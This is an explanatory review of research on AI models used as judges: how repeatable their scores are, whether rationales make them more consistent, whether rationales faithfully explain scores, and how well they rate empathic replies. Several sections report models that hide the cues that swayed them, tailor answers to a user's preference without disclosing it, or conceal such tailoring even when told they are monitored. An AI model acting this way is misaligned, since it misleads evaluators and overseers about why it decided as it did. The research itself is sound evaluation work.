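Rationales could easily make preferences less transitive, because the judge writes a new one for each pair and may use a different criterion each time. Let A be the original reply, B the reply that calls the boss's remark hurtful, and C "I'm sorry for your loss." The judge might prefer A to B because A makes a practical suggestion, B to C because B mentions the dog, and C to A because C doesn't defend the boss. Each reason is sensible, but the three preferences form a cycle, which can happen only in pairwise judging.

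Cao and colleagues found that judges often describe two responses in the same way but weigh their qualities differently. Writing out the description wouldn't remove that difference, though rationales could still raise agreement between judges if they made them all apply the rubric more carefully.

### Scoring the same response again

Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges score responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7, where 0 is greedy decoding and higher values make sampling more random. They counted how often a score matched the judge's most frequent score for that response. Even the most stable judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, matched it only 70% to 80% of the time. For Prometheus 7B and Llama 8B, the match rate was only 40% to 50%.

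These figures somewhat overstate consistency, because the most frequent score is drawn from the same ten ratings it is compared with. A judge that chose between a 3 and a 4 with equal probability would match it 62% of the time on average. If a judge gives a response only two different scores, the match rate can't fall below 50%, so the weakest judges must have given some responses three or more different scores.

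The scores were also bunched near the top of the scale. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene gave even the worse responses average scores of between 7 and 8 out of 10. When the scores of good and bad responses are this close, a one-point change can reverse their order.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models repeat their judgements three times and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha. On SummaC, the models decide whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. On MT-Bench, they choose between two conversations or declare a tie.

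| Judge | Alpha across runs, SummaC | Alpha across runs, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

None of the judges reached 0.8, the conventional threshold for good agreement. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench pairs.

Repeatability also depended on the criterion. When the judges rated news summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had high alphas for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency. Llama, usually the least stable, did best on fluency. The low fluency alphas may be partly due to the correction for chance, which lowers alpha sharply if a judge gives nearly every summary the same score. A judge that scores practicality reliably might still be inconsistent on warmth, so an evaluator should measure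 consistency separately for each.

None of this shows whether a rationale helps. The MT-Bench prompt called for an explanation first and the summary-rating prompt called for scores only, but the tasks differ too much to compare. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran one direct test on SummaC, telling the judges to think step by step before answering. Alpha barely changed, going from 0.326 to 0.322 for Llama, 0.628 to 0.613 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.788 to 0.780 for Qwen3. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 already produce a chain of thought, so only Llama's result compares reasoning with no reasoning. Llama's accuracy, based on a majority vote over three runs, was also about the same (61.4% without the instruction and 60.8% with it).

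### Why not just turn off the randomness?

An evaluator can make a judge perfectly repeatable by setting the temperature to 0. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three small judges pick the best of five answers 100 times. They measured reliability with McDonald's omega, which has a maximum of 1. Omega was exactly 1 at temperature 0, and between 0.42 and 0.80 at the higher temperatures. They call the perfect result "fixed randomness" because repeating one output doesn't show what other outputs the judge could have given, such as rationales based on a different reading of the response.

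Haldar and Hockenmaier found that turning sampling off lowered accuracy on SummaC by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with an average sampled run. They conclude that turning it off hurts performance, but such small differences could be noise. The evidence is better for a majority vote over three sampled runs, which was 1.4 to 3.0 points more accurate than no sampling. However, voting lowered the scores of a reason-first judge at Netflix.

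### What happens without the explanation

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* provides the most direct test of whether explanations make judges more consistent. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality.

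The researchers used two metrics:

- Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. If swapping the answers changes which one the judge prefers on 3 of the 15 pairs, IPI is 3/15 = 0.2. Choosing an answer in one order and declaring a tie in the other also counts as a conflict.
- Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change before they all fitted one ranking, with ties allowed.

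The standard prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict. The researchers then ran the judges again with a prompt that asked for the verdict alone. IPI, in per cent, was:

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.7 | 9.5 | 26.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 | 10.6 | 33.1 | 35.0 |
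| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 13.3 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 46.0 | 41.7 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 27.9 | 29.6 | 46.4 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
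| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| Average | 14.7 | 16.6 | 41.3 | 43.6 |

Without the explanation, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set, but only 7 did on the hard set. The median change was an increase in inconsistency of about one point on both sets. A few judges changed much more, and Qwen3-30B alone accounts for about three quarters of the average increase on the hard set.

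The effect of the explanation seems to vary a lot from model to model, and an evaluator probably can't predict it from a judge's general ability. According to the paper, weaker judges need the explanation on the hard set and top-tier ones can do without it. This fits Gemini-2.5-Pro at one end and Llama-3.1-8B at the other, but not the judges in between. The three that improved most without the explanation were DeepSeek-V3, which rose from eleventh place to third, DeepSeek-V3.1, and GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. All three had been among the five least consistent judges when they gave an explanation.

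Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, so they probably produced a chain of thought even when the prompt asked for the verdict alone. DeepSeek-R1's IPI still rose from 11.5% to 14.2% on the easy set. A visible explanation may therefore help even after a chain of thought, though the change in the prompt's wording could also have caused the rise.

On easy maths questions, 12 of the 13 judges became less consistent when they didn't write an explanation, while on hard ones, 9 of 13 became more consistent. The most likely reason is that the easy set contains right and wrong answers from models of different ability, and working through the problem shows the judge which are right. The hard set comes from one strong model whose answers may often be equally correct, so the judge can only write about minor differences. Two competent replies to the bereaved user are probably more like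 the answers in the hard set.

### Did explanations affect circular preferences?

TOV mostly counts the same conflicts between the two orders that IPI does, rather than circular preferences. A ranking allows only one result per pair, so every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change. TOV therefore can't be lower than 15 × IPI. On the hard set with explanations, the judges' average TOV was 6.57, and conflicts between orders account for at least 6.19 of that. Without explanations, the figures were 6.89 and 6.54.

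The remainder, 0.38 with explanations and 0.35 without, can only come from circular preferences. It understates how common they are, because fixing a conflicting pair can also break a circle without any further change. Still, there is no sign that explanations made the judges' preferences more or less circular.

Keeping the criteria fixed seems to help more. In another experiment, having a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. The researchers conclude that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair, which they call "situational preference". The comparison of replies A, B and C above would be an example. A rubric written in advance would at least make it harder for the judge to switch its reasons.

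The gpt-oss-120b judge became somewhat more consistent at higher reasoning effort, but debates between several copies of a model usually made its verdicts less consistent. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B had an IPI of 64.9% without an explanation, 51.8% with debate, and 41.3% with an ordinary explanation. The paper reports the drop from 64.9% to 51.8% as the one exception in which debate helped, but debate was still worse than simply asking for reasons.

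Training a judge to reason also had mixed effects. On the hard set, the 7B version of JudgeLRM had a lower IPI than its base model (64.3% against 81.5%), while the 3B version had a higher IPI than its base model (75.7% against 68.7%).

### Agreement between judges

None of these experiments tested whether rationales make different judges agree more, but they do show that agreement can be hard to measure. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty compared their three judges once for each of the 100 repetitions, and agreement ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 depending only on the random seed. The middle half of the results lay between 0.395 and 0.469, so the extremes were rare, but an evaluator who compares judges only once could still get one. The explanations couldn't have affected these figures because the prompt asked for the verdict first.

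When 20 graduate students judged 50 of SAGE's questions, their IPI on the hard set was 33.2%, higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro's 25.0%. However, a different student judged each order of the two answers, so the human figure includes disagreement between people, while Gemini was compared only with itself.

### Why consistency isn't validity

A judge that gives every reply a 4 doesn't distinguish good replies from bad ones, but it would get a perfect score of 0 on both SAGE metrics because every pair would be a tie in both orders.

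Real judges can come close to this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared their scores with the average scores of nine people.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores identical | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
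| Average score minus human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

LLaMA-3 was the more consistent judge, but it agreed less with people. The difference in correlation could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.145 to 0.405 for LLaMA-3 and 0.178 to 0.491 for the other judge). The difference in average error is much clearer (25.7 to 29.9 for LLaMA-3 and 17.0 to 20.5 for the other judge), and LLaMA-3 consistently gave scores that were far too high.

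The two judges also correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with people, so agreement between judges doesn't guarantee validity either.

This is a narrow test. GPT-2, a very small and old model, wrote all the responses, and the human raters' scores correlated at 0.967 with one another, which is far more agreement than we should expect on emotional support. With only two judges, the test also can't show that consistent judges are generally worse, and other results suggest the opposite. Across the 13 judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, IPI had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions from RewardBench 2. The three judges in *Rating Roulette* also ranked in the same order for repeatability on MT-Bench as for agreement with people. Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, but making a particular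 judge more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate.

Inconsistency does limit validity, though. If a judge's scores from two runs correlate at 0.5, and the differences between runs are pure noise, then scores from a single run can't correlate with human scores above √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Averaging four runs raises this limit to 0.89. Averaging would barely help the LLaMA-3 judge, whose three scores were nearly always identical.

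## Does the written reasoning explain the score?

A valid and consistent score can still come with a misleading explanation. Suppose a judge gives the reply to the bereaved user a 2 and writes that the reply never mentions the dog. This rationale is faithful if that omission lowered the score. If the judge would have given a 2 anyway, perhaps because the reply is short, the rationale is a post-hoc rationalisation, even though it describes the reply accurately.

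### Why writing the reasons first isn't enough

Putting the rationale first allows it to influence the score but doesn't guarantee that it will. By the end of the prompt, a model may already lean towards a score of 2, which will also tend to make it write criticisms. The criticisms and the score then have a common cause, and the criticisms may not have affected the score.

The score can also depend heavily on the rationale. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines a judge that fills in a reasoning field and then a verdict field, and argues that the judge commits to a verdict while writing the reasoning, then merely copies it into the verdict field. But the rationale still may not reveal why the model wrote "this reply is dismissive" rather than "this reply is kind".

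So we need to test whether the text of the rationale affects the score, and whether the rationale mentions whatever else affected it.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that a judge's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), recorded before the verdict, predict whether the judge will change its choice when two responses swap places. The paper calls this a predictive signal and not a cause, so the result doesn't show that the verdict was already fixed at that point.

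### Altering the rationale

An experimenter can test whether a rationale affects the result by changing or deleting part of it and having the model finish from there. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) does this with reasoning on general problems. It slightly changes the numbers in one step, makes the model answer immediately, and checks whether the answer changes. The paper calls a step "true thinking" if it has a real causal effect on the answer, and "decorative" if it has almost none.

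In the example of the bereaved user, the experimenter could change "It never mentions the dog" in the judge's reasoning to "It mentions the dog's death". If the judgement distribution stays the same, the original sentence probably didn't affect the score. Comparing only the most likely scores could miss a small effect.

Neither result is conclusive. The score might stay the same because the other criticisms are enough for a 2, or because the judge still has the reply in its input and disregards the false sentence. If the score changes, this shows that text in that position affects the score, possibly including text the judge would never have generated itself.

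### Planting a cue

In the other standard test, the experimenter adds an irrelevant cue to the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is B. If the cue changes the model's answer, the experimenter checks whether the reasoning mentions it. This test goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), whose *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* showed that models pushed towards an answer wrote chains of thought that justified it without mentioning the cue.

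Current reasoning models do better than this, but unevenly. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Hints that appealed to the user's opinion were among the least acknowledged, at 53.9%. This matters for judging because an evaluator's prompt can easily reveal which response the evaluator prefers.

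These questions have right answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to subjective content in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models, for example, how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included evidence of the user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative, or utilitarian or deontological. In cases where the model took no firm position without this evidence, adding it led the model to follow the user's preference roughly half the time.

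They also used a stricter standard, which required the chain of thought to state an intention to tailor the answer, not just mention the cue. If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those come with such a statement, the model tailors its answer without saying so in 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 20% of cases.

All 15 models disclosed tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. They also disclosed it 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the same text came from a software tool instead of the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. A judge that retrieves a user's history before grading a reply is in a similar position.

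Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that omitting a hint doesn't prove a rationale unfaithful, because any short text must leave things out. In some models, more than half of the rationales that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the chain of thought without appearing in it. For instance, a label saying that a counsellor wrote the reply might lead a judge to write "measured and professional", which might then raise the score. The rationale would have helped produce the score, but an evaluator who read it wouldn't learn about the label.

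This objection seems right, but it doesn't help an evaluator much. To find out whether the judge favours counsellors, the evaluator needs the rationale to mention the label, however the label influenced the score.

### Do judges admit what moved them?

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) ran the planted-cue test on two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. It labelled one response as new and the other as old, or attributed them to different kinds of author, and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first response 42% of the time when the second was labelled "written recently (in 2025)", and 72% of the time when the first had that label. Neither judge ever mentioned a label in its reasons.

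Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended this to six judges and six kinds of label, using 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short creative texts. The judges mentioned the labels in about 10% of their reasons on factual answers and 2% on creative writing. The clearest comparison is for the labels "new" and "old", with two judges that often mentioned them:

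| Judge | Verdict shift, factual | Label mentioned, factual | Verdict shift, creative | Label mentioned, creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 57% | 29% | 5% |

The labels swayed these judges almost as much on creative writing, but their rationales hardly ever mentioned the labels. Perhaps "more up to date" makes more sense as a reason to prefer a factual answer than a story, so the judges wrote about imagery or pacing instead. If so, rationales may be least informative where the criteria are vaguest, which would be a problem for judging emotional support.

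However, a model can mention a label without being influenced by it. On factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned the supposed author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, though these labels hardly affected its choices. The average mention rates also include gender labels, which had little effect, so reasons that didn't mention them were accurate on that point.

In both studies, the judges gave their choice before their reason. The results therefore show that rationales written after the choice omit important influences, but leave open whether rationales written before it do too.

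### Five ways to label the same two texts

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compare protocols directly. A good judge, they argue, should be "cue-invariant": if the texts stay the same and only an irrelevant label changes, neither the verdict nor the explanation should change. They tested this under five conditions:

- Blind: the summaries have no labels.
- Truth: each summary has a label saying whether a language model (LLM) or a traditional program that extracts sentences (TradML) wrote it.
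- Flip: the labels are the wrong way round.
- Placebo: the summaries have credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- Reveal-After: the judge gives a verdict with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and may revise it.

The data consist of 1,000 summaries of documents on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. In most experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other, so that quality couldn't explain a preference. This means that even the "true" labels are fictional for these pairs. Two people checked 100 pairs and rated 94 and 92 of them, respectively, as ties. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

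For verdicts, the researchers measured how often a judge recognised a tie in the Blind condition, how evenly its other choices were split, and how much labels changed its choices. One of their main scores is the share of these changes that went towards the side the label favoured, which can mislead when few verdicts change. Under one protocol, Qwen2.5 scored 0.77 even though only 1.0% of its verdicts moved towards the favoured side and 0.3% moved away.

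They compared the labelled explanation with the blind one for pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the two vectors. They also checked whether the explanation was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other label.

### Proof-Before-Preference

Tapwal and colleagues compared three protocols. The baseline asks for a verdict and a brief explanation. The criterion-by-criterion prompt tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Proof-Before-Preference, an evidence-locking protocol, has three stages:

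1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict.
2. With the notes fixed, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. It adds up the scores to get a verdict and justifies this by referring to the notes.

The paper's tables give counts for each judge. Averaged over the five judges, the percentage of verdicts that favoured summary 1 and the percentage of ties were:

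| Labels | Baseline: summary 1 | Baseline: tie | Criteria: summary 1 | Criteria: tie | Proof first: summary 1 | Proof first: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 50.6 | 0 | 14.5 | 76.3 | 5.4 | 89.3 |
| Truth | 92.2 | 0 | 78.6 | 14.4 | 5.8 | 88.7 |
| Flip | 86.2 | 0 | 78.1 | 14.0 | 5.7 | 88.7 |
| Placebo | 75.8 | 0 | 57.7 | 15.8 | 5.9 | 88.6 |

Labels had a large effect under the first two protocols and almost none under Proof-Before-Preference. The paper doesn't report confidence intervals, but with 1,000 pairs per judge, these differences are too big to be sampling noise.

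The criterion-by-criterion prompt did well on blind pairs, producing ties on most of them, but most of those ties disappeared when labels were added. In separate tests, padding one summary with redundant text moved 9% to 14% of verdicts towards that summary under the criterion prompt, 4% to 11% under the baseline and at most 2% under Proof-Before-Preference. A more confident tone had similar effects. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency give the judge more ways to reward an assertive style.

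This doesn't establish that reasoning first makes judges more suggestible, because the experiment may not have included an ordinary reason-first judge. The paper describes the criterion prompt as requiring notes before the verdict, but the printed prompt asks for the verdict first and then an explanation. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, they compared two score-first protocols with a staged one.

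### How strong is the evidence?

It isn't clear that the judges were following the labels. With the true labels, they favoured summary 1, which carried the LLM label. Flipping the labels should have moved them to summary 2, but they still favoured summary 1. In the methods section, the favoured side under Flip is summary 2, but in the appendix tables it is summary 1. If the labels did switch, the judges ignored the labels' content, and perhaps any label pushed them towards summary 1. If the labels didn't switch, Flip repeated the Truth condition.

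Under the baseline, Mistral chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs with flipped labels and in all 1,000 with true ones. Yet when it saw the flipped labels and then the true ones, it changed 76% of its verdicts. It seems to have reacted to the correction rather than to the labels themselves. Under Proof-Before-Preference, the judges revised only 5% to 22% of their verdicts, so the protocol at least made them less likely to change their verdicts.

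The results on explanations are the weakest part of the paper. Tapwal and colleagues report that labels changed the explanations by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. Their formula is (1 − cosine)/2, where the cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, so these figures imply cosines of −0.50 to −0.62. It would be very surprising for two explanations of the same pair of summaries to be nearly opposite in meaning. The share of explanations that leaned towards the favoured label was at most about 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it doesn't show any alignment without a comparison with the blind explanations.

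The figures for the padding test are more believable. Explanations changed by 0.08 to 0.11 under Proof-Before-Preference, 0.14 to 0.18 under the baseline and 0.22 to 0.28 under the criterion prompt. But stable explanations aren't necessarily faithful, and the researchers themselves call cue-invariance necessary but not sufficient.

The biggest gap is that these pairs don't show whether Proof-Before-Preference can recognise a better summary, because a tie was nearly always the right verdict. A judge that called everything a tie would have beaten all three protocols, and Proof-Before-Preference called 82% to 94% of blind pairs ties, depending on the judge. The researchers would need to run it on pairs of unequal quality. They did compare language-model summaries with much worse extracted ones, and the judges almost always chose the language-model summaries. But the researchers don't say which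 protocol they used, and the absence of any ties suggests it was the baseline.

### What would have to be shown for subjective responses?

A summary can be checked against its source, but a quotation from a subjective reply can be interpreted in more than one way. In the reply to the bereaved user, the judge could quote "Your boss probably means well" as evidence of either a gentle attempt at reassurance or taking the boss's side. Even if the quotation stays the same, the judge's interpretation can change, and interpretation accounted for most of the variance in the earlier example. The printed prompt for Proof-Before-Preference also shows the labels while the judge writes its notes, so if a label biases the notes, the protocol locks in that bias.

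A convincing test would need pairs of replies that several people had rated, including pairs with a clear favourite and pairs that divided the raters. It would compare Proof-Before-Preference with an ordinary reason-first prompt that also allowed ties. Irrelevant labels should not change the protocol's verdicts, and it should still rank the original reply above "Cheer up, it was only a dog". It should not automatically report a tie when raters disagree, because they may have strong opposing preferences rather than be indifferent.

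The experimenters would have to choose the labels carefully as well. Someone who receives a condolence message may reasonably care whether a friend or a machine wrote it, so a judge that takes this into account isn't necessarily biased.

When the irrelevant cue is a label, the evaluator can delete it, so Proof-Before-Preference would be more useful against cues that are part of the response, such as padding or a confident tone.

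### Reasons the judge reads

Some studies give the judge reasons written by another model and measure how easily those reasons persuade it. These are easy to confuse with studies of reason-first judging, in which the judge writes its own reasons before scoring.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had one model answer a question and then showed a judge either the answer alone or the answer with the answering model's chain of thought. On a set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were right. The percentage of correct verdicts and the percentage of answers that the judge accepted were:

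| Judge | Correct verdicts, answer only | Correct verdicts, with reasoning | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 33.2 | 57.8 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4 | 76.2 | 55.8 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 | 84.0 | 43.0 | 18.8 |

The weak judge accepted almost every answer once it had read fluent reasoning. DeepSeek and Claude used the reasoning to find mistakes, but Claude's rejection rate for right answers also rose from about 9% to 44%. Even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a better answering model.

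When Qwen3-8B read the reasoning on easy maths problems, it began accepting 99% of the answers. Its correct verdicts rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but 94% of the answers were right, so accepting every answer would have scored almost as well.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, kept the answers fixed and varied only the explanations. Fourteen multimodal judges assessed answers to questions about medical scans, charts and other images. Without an explanation, they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. A plain justification lowered this rate by 12.7 points, and a chain of thought by 13.8. Arguments that used deliberate persuasion techniques were no more misleading, lowering it by 12.5 points.

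The judges also rejected fewer right answers, down from 23.3% to 12.6% with a plain justification. To separate leniency from discernment, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge separates right from wrong answers better, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. With the average rates above, d′ rises from 0.54 to 0.61 and c falls from −0.46 to −0.84, so the explanations mainly made the judges more lenient. The paper's own averages, calculated judge by judge, show the same pattern, with no clear change in d′.

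The content of the explanation affected how strict the judges were. Generic text with no specific support made them very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers after reading a plausible explanation, though Luna became more lenient on a second dataset.

Asking the judges to reason before their verdict didn't remove the effect. Telling them to be conservative increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and telling them to answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%, but this varied a lot between judges.

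Both studies used only questions with a right answer. But chatbots often justify their advice, and the reply to the bereaved user could have added, "Many grief counsellors recommend keeping busy." If such sentences make a judge more lenient, chatbots that explain their advice will get higher scores than equally good ones that don't. For a subjective response, it is hard to say how much of the increase in score is undeserved, since a grieving person might find the explanation helpful.

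### What is an unfaithful rationale good for?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should not treat a chain of thought as an adequate explanation without further checks, but that it remains useful for communication and monitoring. The most practical use of an LLM judge's written reasoning is probably to find mistakes.

An evaluator can find mistakes in a judge's written reasoning without knowing whether they affected the score. For example, the judge might write that the reply tells the user to get another dog when it doesn't, or use a criterion that isn't in the rubric, such as length. The reasoning can also show some biases. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, although they didn't reveal every bias the paper tested.

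A second model can do some of this checking. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses one to decide whether a rationale names a specific, substantive difference between two answers. Generic praise such as "more complete" and remarks about formatting don't pass. A judge whose rationales often fail this test may not be using the rubric, and an evaluator can check for this in a sample of rationales before collecting human ratings.

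An obvious mistake in a rationale is a good reason to distrust the score, but a sensible rationale is only weak evidence for the score, because a judge swayed by a label can write one too. Two judges can also give the same score to a piece of ethical advice for quite different moral reasons. An evaluator who finds a mistake should clarify the rubric, run the judge again, and see whether the score changes. Correcting the rationale and adjusting the score by hand isn't enough, since the score may have come from something other than the written reasoning.

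## How well do LLM judges rate emotional content?

The obvious way to test an LLM judge's grades for emotional support (as opposed to its reasons) is to compare those grades with people's ratings of the same conversations.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, using 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in February 2026. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as almost as good as human experts and much better than non-experts. The numbers in the 2025 preprint mostly fit that description, with one worrying exception.

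The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, each with its own rating framework:

- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions: whether the response shows an understanding of the person's feelings, whether it is relevant, and whether it is easy to understand.
- EPITOME has three questions about replies on Reddit: whether they express warmth, explore the person's experience, and communicate an understanding of it.
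- Perceived Empathy has nine questions, such as how understood or accepted the reply would make the person feel.
- Lend an Ear, which the researchers devised, has six questions. Three cover good habits, such as encouraging the person to say more, and three cover bad ones, such as giving unsolicited advice.

Three experts, who all co-wrote the paper, answered all 21 questions. Two were senior communications professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions, and crowdworkers had also rated the conversations.

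The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts. For the crowd and the experts it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives this last figure as 0.20, but its table supports 0.33.)

Gemini was probably a little worse than a fourth expert would have been, though still much closer to the experts than the crowd was. Its 0.60 measures agreement with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than any one expert's. If each expert's rating is a shared signal plus independent noise, and two experts agree at 0.58, an equally good fourth expert would agree with the median of the other three at about 0.66.

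The comparison with the crowd isn't quite fair either. Gemini's prompt included a long guide to empathic listening, with advice such as "Validate First, Solve Later", and three examples with experts' scores. The crowdworkers had little or no training, though those who rated EPITOME had up to an hour. Even so, the crowdworkers agreed more closely with the experts than Gemini did on three of the 21 questions, including the one about warmth.

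### Advice is easier to rate than understanding

Agreement varied a lot from question to question. These are some of the weighted kappas:

| What the raters judged | Between experts (median pair) | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's experience | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Turning the focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
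| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicating understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Raters can point to the sentence where a speaker gives advice or asks a question. To decide whether the speaker understood the listener's feelings, they have to guess what the speaker meant and how the listener felt, and neither is in the transcript. In the reply to the bereaved user, any rater can see that "keeping busy helps" is advice, but it is much less clear whether "I'm sorry" shows understanding.

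Low agreement between experts can also come from one dissenter. On communicating understanding, two experts agreed at 0.62, while the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The median rating will mostly follow the two who agree, which may be why Gemini matched it fairly well.

The exception is dismissing emotions, where the experts agreed moderately well with each other but Gemini's ratings hardly matched theirs. GPT-4o and Claude did no better in a supplementary test (kappas of 0.11 and 0.14). Dismissals may have been rare, which makes kappa unstable, but the experts reached 0.49 on the same 50 conversations. Such low agreement with experts is a serious weakness in a judge of emotional support, which would need to catch sentences like "Your boss probably means well."

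Kumar and colleagues report that Krippendorff's alpha among the three models ranged from 0.51 to 0.75 across the questions. The models therefore agreed reasonably well with one another about dismissed emotions, even though all three disagreed with the experts. This is another case where agreement among judges is weak evidence of validity.

The paper also argues against measuring this kind of judgement with F1, which the Netflix study used. When one expert and the crowd rated how accepted a reply would make someone feel on a seven-point scale, their ratings had an F1 of 16.4. When the researchers grouped the same ratings into "low" and "high", F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on where they split the scale.

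### With and without a chain of thought

Gemini's prompt for the main results ended by telling it to respond with only the number, so the headline figure of 0.60 comes from a visibly score-only judge. The supplement compares this few-shot prompt (one that includes scored examples) with a chain-of-thought prompt. Averaging the kappas between each model and the median expert within each framework gives:

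| Framework | Gemini, few-shot | Gemini, chain of thought | GPT-4o, few-shot | GPT-4o, chain of thought | Claude, few-shot | Claude, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
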